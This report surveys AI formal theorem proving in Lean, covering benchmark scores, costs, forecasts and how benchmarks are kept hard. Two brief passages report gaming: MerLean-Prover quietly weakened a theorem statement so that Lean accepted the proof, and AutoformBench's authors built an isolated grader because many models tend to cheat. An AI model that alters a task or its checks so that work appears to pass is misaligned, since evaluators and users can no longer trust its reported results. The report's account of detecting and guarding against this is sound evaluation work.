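For the Putnam exam, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem and assessed each proof 64 times, for 4,096 assessments per problem. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, until one passed all 64 assessments. Experts agreed with the model about the problems it rated as completely solved. This is good evidence that an informal verifier can work on competition problems, though the amount of computing resembles that of formal provers' large searches.

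### Why formal provers lagged

Gemini 2.5 Pro proved about 83% of the Putnam problems in English with one attempt at each. In Lean, it proved only 49.1% of the much easier miniF2F problems, even with 16,384 attempts at each, so its main difficulty was Lean rather than the mathematics.

Lean was hard for language models partly because their training data contained so little of it. Tsoukalas and colleagues listed weakness in "low-resource languages", those with little training text, among the main faults that PutnamBench exposed. For example, GPT-4o tended to write outdated Lean 3.

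Formal proofs are also much longer than informal ones. In the Lean chat discussion that included Xue, one participant compared Harmonic's 96,000-character formal solution to Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO with a 6,400-character informal proof of Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO. The formal proof was 15 times as long, though the problems are different. Human graders accept a proof that skips routine steps, while Lean needs each step or a tactic that can fill it in. Longer proofs give a model more chances to make a mistake. If mathlib lacks a standard result that a contestant could cite, the prover also has to prove it.

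### Why the lag shrank

From mid-2025, the leading formal provers used informal models to plan their proofs. Hilbert, for example, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored 83% in English. Within about three months of that result, Hilbert had turned the model's reasoning into formal proofs of 70% of PutnamBench. With a weaker informal model, it solved only 13%. Logical Intelligence describes Aleph as a program that plans and combines calls to other reasoning models, and paired it with GPT-5.2 for PutnamBench. Such a system can improve as soon as a better informal model comes out, without years of collecting formal proofs.

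General-purpose models had also become good programmers, able to read an error message and repair their code. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, tested how much this matters on 50 PutnamBench problems. They compared a single direct call to each model, a coding agent that could run Lean, and their full system, in which an independent reviewer sends faulty work back for revision. The results are provisional:

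| Model | Direct call | Coding agent | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 4 | 13 |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved every problem with the full system, could rarely write a valid Lean proof without help. Compiler feedback seems to have closed more of the gap than fluency in Lean did. The other three models gained little from the coding agent alone, perhaps because they were worse at correcting their own work over a long session. The full system also used more compute. DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score is probably partly due to the harness, since the cheaper V4 Flash has solved most or all of PutnamBench in other harnesses.

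Logical Intelligence argued in December 2025 that its results had essentially closed the gap between natural language and Lean on this benchmark. This was about right for the share of problems solved, but the formal proofs still took much more work than informal ones.

### A steady climb or a jump?

The record score on PutnamBench rose from 7% to 50% between April and July 2025, but in log-odds this was only slightly faster than the average pace from July 2024 to January 2026. Those three months made up 17% of the period and 22% of the total rise in log-odds. The percentage rose so quickly because many problems were of similar difficulty and the best systems had reached that level.

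A benchmark whose scores are rising steeply does not always saturate quickly, though forecasters often expect it to. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, some forecasters had predicted for this reason that a software-engineering benchmark would reach about 90% by the end of the year, but it ended the year near 80%.

Progress on PutnamBench also varied in pace. Log-odds rose by only 0.28 between October 2024 and February 2025, then by 1.8 in less than three months, though the early figures depend on very few problems. The acceleration is clearer on miniF2F, where log-odds rose by about 0.03 a month up to May 2024 and by 0.19 a month over the following year, as developers trained on millions of translated problems and then added long reasoning. The final rise to 5.49 looks even steeper, partly because solving 243 problems instead of 242 adds 0.70.

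Higher spending explains some of these gains, but its share varied:

- **miniF2F, August 2024 to August 2025.** With 32 attempts per problem, the best score among DeepSeek's and Goedel's whole-proof models rose from 50.0% to 88.1%, or 2.0 in log-odds. More attempts cannot explain this, although each attempt became longer.
- **PutnamBench, April to July 2025.** Seed-Prover's light budget of 64 to 256 proofs was enough for 30.6%, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had used 1,024 attempts for 7%. About two-thirds of the rise in log-odds therefore came without more attempts, and the rest came from Seed-Prover's larger budget.
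- **PutnamBench, July to September 2025.** Hilbert scored 55.9% in one run and 70.0% in several. Repeated runs account for almost three-quarters of its lead over Seed-Prover.
- **PutnamBench, November 2025 to January 2026.** Aleph Prover's total rose from 500 to 668 as its spending limit rose tenfold, though more expensive models and corrected statements also contributed.

Spending mattered most near the end, when it seems to have brought high scores forward by about seven months. Aleph Prover had solved 637 problems by December 2025 at an average of $54, according to Logical Intelligence, and Goedel-Architect solved 642 by July 2026 for about a tenth of that. At similar budgets, formal provers probably lagged informal models by closer to a year than six months. Gemini scored 83% in June 2025 with one attempt per problem. The first low-cost formal result at that level in the published record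 was Goedel-Architect's 89% a year later, at $1.47 per problem.

### Forecasts

Few people published forecasts for these benchmarks. The most direct is Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025), a prediction market on PutnamBench with an average forecast of October 2028. The best Lean score was 47 of 657 in July 2025, when the market's background text was written. Aleph Prover passed 95% in Lean about six months later.

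The forecast has not failed, though, because the question requires one AI model to score 95% in Lean, Isabelle and Coq. The best Isabelle and Coq scores listed on the market's page were 4 and 1. Current models could probably do far better, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved ten of the 12 new Putnam problems in Rocq, but most developers test only in Lean. The market also had very little trading. Its probabilities for each two-year period up to 2040 were all between 11% and 16%, which suggests that nobody had thought much about the date.

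Forecasters on Barnett's question predicted 95% for MATH, and the outcome was 94.8%. The prediction shown seems to date from the end of the question, when most of the relevant scores were already public, which makes its accuracy less impressive.

In a better-known forecast, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. In 2024, AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3, which counted as the hardest under his rules because it was a combinatorics problem and Problem 6 was algebra. In 2025, Seed-Prover and DeepSeekMath-V2 solved every problem except Problem 6. AI apparently did not solve the hardest problem in any of those years, though it came much closer than 4% might suggest.

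Traders in another market, Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #4*, forecast that an AI would earn credit as first or joint first author of a mathematics paper 37 months after one model had scored 95% on miniF2F, MATH and a set of science questions. miniF2F scores first passed 95% in July 2025, so the forecast date would be August 2028 at the earliest. By October 2026, Zhang and colleagues had cited an AI resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, formalized in Lean, and autonomous solutions to four open questions from a database of Erdős's conjectures. Those results may not meet the market's criteria, which also require the AI to help decide what to prove.

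## Formal benchmarks that provers have not exhausted

Provers that did well on miniF2F and PutnamBench soon did well on other self-contained problems, including graduate-level ones. Progress has been slower on theorems that depend on definitions and basic results missing from mathlib. Several newer benchmarks focus on these theorems, and the best systems of late 2026 still fail some of their tasks.

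### Advanced algebra and combinatorics

Seed-Prover 1.5 and Leanstral 1.5 each solved almost 90% of PutnamBench but only about a third of FATE-X, a set of advanced algebra problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 is the lemma-based system from December 2025. Leanstral 1.5 is an open model that the French company Mistral AI released in July 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, the model revises its proofs using feedback from Lean and also solves all of miniF2F.

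| Benchmark | Seed-Prover 1.5 | Leanstral 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 88% | 87% |
| FATE-H | 80% | 87% |
| FATE-X | 33% | 34% |
| CombiBench | 48% | |

FATE is a series of algebra benchmarks. FATE-H has 100 problems from research papers, doctoral exams and textbooks. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes FATE-X as going beyond both doctoral exams and mathlib. About 38% of FATE-X tasks introduce new definitions, with an average of 2.4 each. Mathlib has no theorems about a newly defined object, so a prover may have to prove even its simplest properties.

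New definitions can't be the only difficulty, though. Leanstral missed 66 of FATE-X's 100 problems, and only 38 of the 100 have new definitions, so it missed at least 28 that have none.

FATE-H can still be expensive for a general-purpose agent. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) describes tests of Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, with a limit of $1 per problem. A run of all 100 problems cost about $90 to $98, depending on the search tool, so most attempts must have come close to the limit.

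CombiBench has 100 combinatorics problems, from school level to the IMO. Combinatorics is rare in miniF2F and is AlphaProof's weakest subject. Many CombiBench problems concern objects that mathlib doesn't define, such as magic squares, so their statements include the necessary definitions.

Most of the failures seem to be on olympiad problems. *VERITAS* (2026) reports a test on the 55 CombiBench problems that ask only for a proof, 29 from a textbook and 26 from olympiads. With five attempts per problem, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, solved ten, all from the textbook. With a guided search it solved 17, mostly from the textbook.

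Seed-Prover 1.5 scored 48% on CombiBench a year ago, and current models would probably do better. Wizwand's *Combibench*, a page that tracks published scores, still gives 48% as the record, but it lists only two results. Some early CombiBench statements were also faulty, which may explain part of the shortfall.

### Graduate-level theorems

FormalQualBench consists of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. They include named results such as the Banach–Stone theorem, whose proofs can require a long series of supporting lemmas.

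Li and colleagues reported in May 2026 that MerLean-Prover, using Claude Opus 4.7, proved all 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam exam but only 10 of the 23 FormalQualBench theorems. The next best system on FormalQualBench, OpenGauss, proved eight, and Claude Code without additions proved four.

MerLean-Prover proved a theorem by Burnside about permutation groups after running into several problems. Its first plan had six statements. Lean accepted a proof of one of them, but a checking agent found that the system had weakened the statement. A later lemma was false as stated because it lacked a hypothesis. Other lemmas were too hard to prove in one piece, and the plan eventually grew to 32 statements.

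Nine of the ten proofs finished within the four-hour limit, and the tenth exceeded it by 40 minutes. The average cost was $118. In a separate trial on the Banach–Stone theorem, the plan grew to 58 statements and the proof took 17 hours. Li's team suspects that the system had chosen an approach for which mathlib had few useful lemmas.

The score of 10 is probably out of date, because *FormalQualBench* predicted that provers would come close to solving the whole set within a few months.

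Another graduate-level benchmark has already saturated. In March 2026, the best model in *FormalProofBench* solved 33.5% of the problems, which came from qualifying exams and standard textbooks. On 29 October, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), apparently a later version of the same benchmark, listed four models at 100%, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at an average cost of $0.56 per problem. According to Epoch AI, the test uses 100 private problems and allows up to 40 rounds of work on each. Graduate-level material alone is therefore no longer a serious obstacle.

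### Proofs about software

VeriSoftBench contains 500 proof tasks from 23 Lean projects, most of them about software. The projects have their own definitions and lemmas, so a prover has to use an unfamiliar library as well as mathlib.

Provers have exhausted a subset of 100 tasks on subjects including compilers, type systems and circuits. Lwin lists earlier scores of 65 for a system using Gemini 3 Pro, 69 for Aristotle and 94 for Aleph Prover. Claude Code with Opus 5 then solved all 100 tasks for $135, without any special tools for Lean.

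Systems still differ when only solutions that rely on nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms are counted. Some projects contain lemmas with gaps in their proofs, and the benchmark accepts solutions that cite them. Only 89 of Claude Code's 100 solutions met the stricter standard. With the Forall harness, the same model produced 96 that did, so at least seven of the other 11 tasks could be solved without those lemmas. Lwin didn't test the remaining 400 tasks, so the full benchmark may still be useful.

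### The lean-eval leaderboard

The lean-eval benchmark, on Lean's website, accepts new problems as well as new solutions. Problems for its *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* should be hard theorems, usually with a known informal proof, whose statements need at most about a page of definitions beyond mathlib. The organizers dropped any candidate problem that Aristotle could solve in a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage in the ranking.

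At first, even a prover that had solved nearly all of PutnamBench scored much lower on these benchmarks. Aleph Prover had solved 668 of the 672 PutnamBench problems by January 2026. In May, Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph had solved 27 of 55 Lean formalization problems, probably an early version of lean-eval. Seed-Prover had solved 26 and Aristotle 24. On a separate set of 41 theorems from research papers, Aleph solved 14, twice as many as any other system.

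Scores then rose quickly. In an early, undated copy of the lean-eval ranking, Seed-Prover is first with 45 solved problems, apparently out of 112. In a later copy, also undated, AxiomProver is first with 264, apparently out of 304. If those totals are right, the top prover's share of solved problems rose from 40% to 87% while the benchmark nearly tripled in size.

AxiomProver's solved problems include major theorems of modern mathematics. One is the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Zahl proved. It concerns sets in space that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction, and it states that every such set has dimension 3. The main part of the Lean statement fits on one line:

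`theorem wang_zahl_kakeya_dimH (hK : IsKakeya K) : dimH K = 3`

Another solved problem is Milnor's theorem that some seven-dimensional spaces are topologically the same as a sphere but have a different smooth structure.

lean-eval accepts any correct solution, including one produced with human help, so its ranking does not measure how much a prover can do alone. Lwin used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to prove that every computation terminates in the calculus of constructions, a formal language closely related to Lean's foundations. The proof has about 28,600 lines in 233 files, and a person gave the system strategic guidance.

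### Building the missing theory

PutnamBench statements supply every definition that a prover needs, apart from the answer to some problems. Some lean-eval problems leave whole definitions blank. One of them asks for the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object with a group operation that mathematicians use to study the curve. The prover has to supply:

- the curve's genus, which is a whole number
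- the Jacobian and its group operation
- proofs that the Jacobian has the expected geometric properties, including a dimension equal to the genus
- a map from the curve to the Jacobian that sends a chosen point to zero
- a proof that any other map from the curve to an object of the same kind, if it also sends that point to zero, factors through the Jacobian in exactly one way

The last requirement rules out trivial answers, such as defining every Jacobian as a single point. Only constant maps factor through a point, and many curves have non-constant ones. AxiomProver's list of solved problems includes this problem.

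Arnal's team, mostly at Meta, built AutoformBench to test this kind of work on a larger scale. Its 341 tasks come from 24 textbooks, lecture notes and other advanced sources. The team chose theorems that are not in mathlib, but for which mathlib has enough related material to make progress possible. People with at least a doctorate wrote the formal statements and the definitions those statements need. The prover receives these along with the informal proof, and has to write the Lean proof and any supporting theory. About two-thirds of the tasks require one proof, and the rest require between two and 59.

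In November 2026, the team published results for nine models, each with one run per task and a limit of $200. The models could edit files, run Lean and search mathlib. When a conversation became too long, the harness replaced it with a summary and the model continued from there. The last column compares costs on the 129 tasks that every model solved. For each task, the team divided a model's cost by that of the cheapest model, and the column gives the median ratio:

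| Model | Tasks solved | Solved before the first summary | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 281 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 200 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 176 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 79 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 96 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 79 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 106 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 | 9.7 |

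The same tasks tended to be hard for all the models. GPT-6 Astra solved 66 tasks that no other model solved, and failed on only one that another model solved. No model solved the remaining 59 tasks.

Supporting lemmas and definitions made up 94% of the code that GPT-6 Astra's proofs relied on. Of its 281 solutions, 93% used additional lemmas and 73% introduced new definitions. Length alone does not set the tasks apart from Putnam problems, and a task can clearly be hard for other reasons. The median solution added 319 lines of Lean, while the proofs from Aleph Prover's first PutnamBench run averaged 730, though the two systems probably write at different lengths.

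The nine models' average success rate was 66% on tasks with one proof to complete and 33% on tasks with more than one. Difficulty also varied by subject. Of the 59 unsolved tasks, 15 came from notes on elliptic curves and ten from notes on Lie groups, while the best model solved every task from high-dimensional statistics. Arnal and colleagues found little sign that particular models were better at particular subjects, so the differences between subjects probably come from the tasks themselves and from how much of the necessary theory mathlib already contains.

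Some models also stopped too early. The team compared its own harness with Claude Code, using Opus 5 in both. Claude Code solved 20 tasks that the team's harness did not. In 18 of these, both followed the same mathematical approach, but the team's harness stopped before finishing the proof.

Repeated runs would not have helped much. In a smaller test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 of 72 tasks in each of three runs, and 45 different tasks across all three. The whole-proof models of 2025, by contrast, gained many miniF2F problems from extra attempts. An agent that can run Lean makes many attempts within a single run, so a second run adds less. Without any means of running Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only four of the 72 tasks.

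Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with access to the textbooks' informal proofs and 200 without, a difference within chance variation. The team thinks current models already know this mathematics well, so the main obstacle is building the theory in Lean.

### Keeping a benchmark useful

The simplest defence against saturation is to add problems. In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues start with 110 theorems, mostly from Wikipedia, and plan to add 20 every six months. New problems also reduce the risk that models have trained on the solutions. But scores from different dates are then based on different sets of problems, as they already are on lean-eval.

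Live Lean Triathlon also varies how much help the prover receives. The prover gets the formal statement alone, with an informal proof, or with a series of lemmas stated in Lean. In a test on 20 of the theorems, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 40% from the statement alone and 70% with either kind of help. It reached the higher figure faster with the lemmas than with the informal proof.

Cao's team took this as evidence that provers need guidance, but it also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, given only the statements, eventually solved more problems than Claude did with the lemmas. Claude worked quickly and stopped early, while DeepSeek continued for much longer. Stopping early may therefore explain much of Claude's low unaided score.

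It is more difficult to check that the statements of hard problems are correct. Of the 110 theorems in Live Lean Triathlon, 69 had no complete formal proof when the team described the benchmark, so some of their statements could be false. AutoformBench relies on review. A second expert checked each statement, and so did Arnal's team with the help of AI models. They also corrected a textbook formula that lacked two factors of one half. A few of the 59 unsolved tasks could still contain mistakes.

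Checking has become stricter too. After a run on AutoformBench, the grader copies only the model's proof files into a fresh copy of the task, so changes to any other file have no effect. Comparator and nanoda then check the proofs. Arnal and colleagues consider this necessary because many leading models tend to cheat. lean-eval also uses comparator.

However, strict checking and secrecy cannot keep a benchmark hard. ProofBench's problems were private, yet four models reached 100%. Those models still differ in cost. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $2.70 per problem, almost five times as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

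AutoformBench includes cost in its ranking by recording how many tasks each model solves at every budget up to $200. Developers with less money can choose a lower limit and still compare their results. The full test is expensive because models spend the most on tasks they cannot solve. Running the nine models cost $125,606, and 62% of that went to failed runs.

Even these tasks are small compared with the largest formal proofs by AI. GPT-6 Astra's longest solution to an AutoformBench task added 2,763 lines. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude completed the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days and wrote about 14 million lines of Lean. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann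 Hypothesis* (2026).
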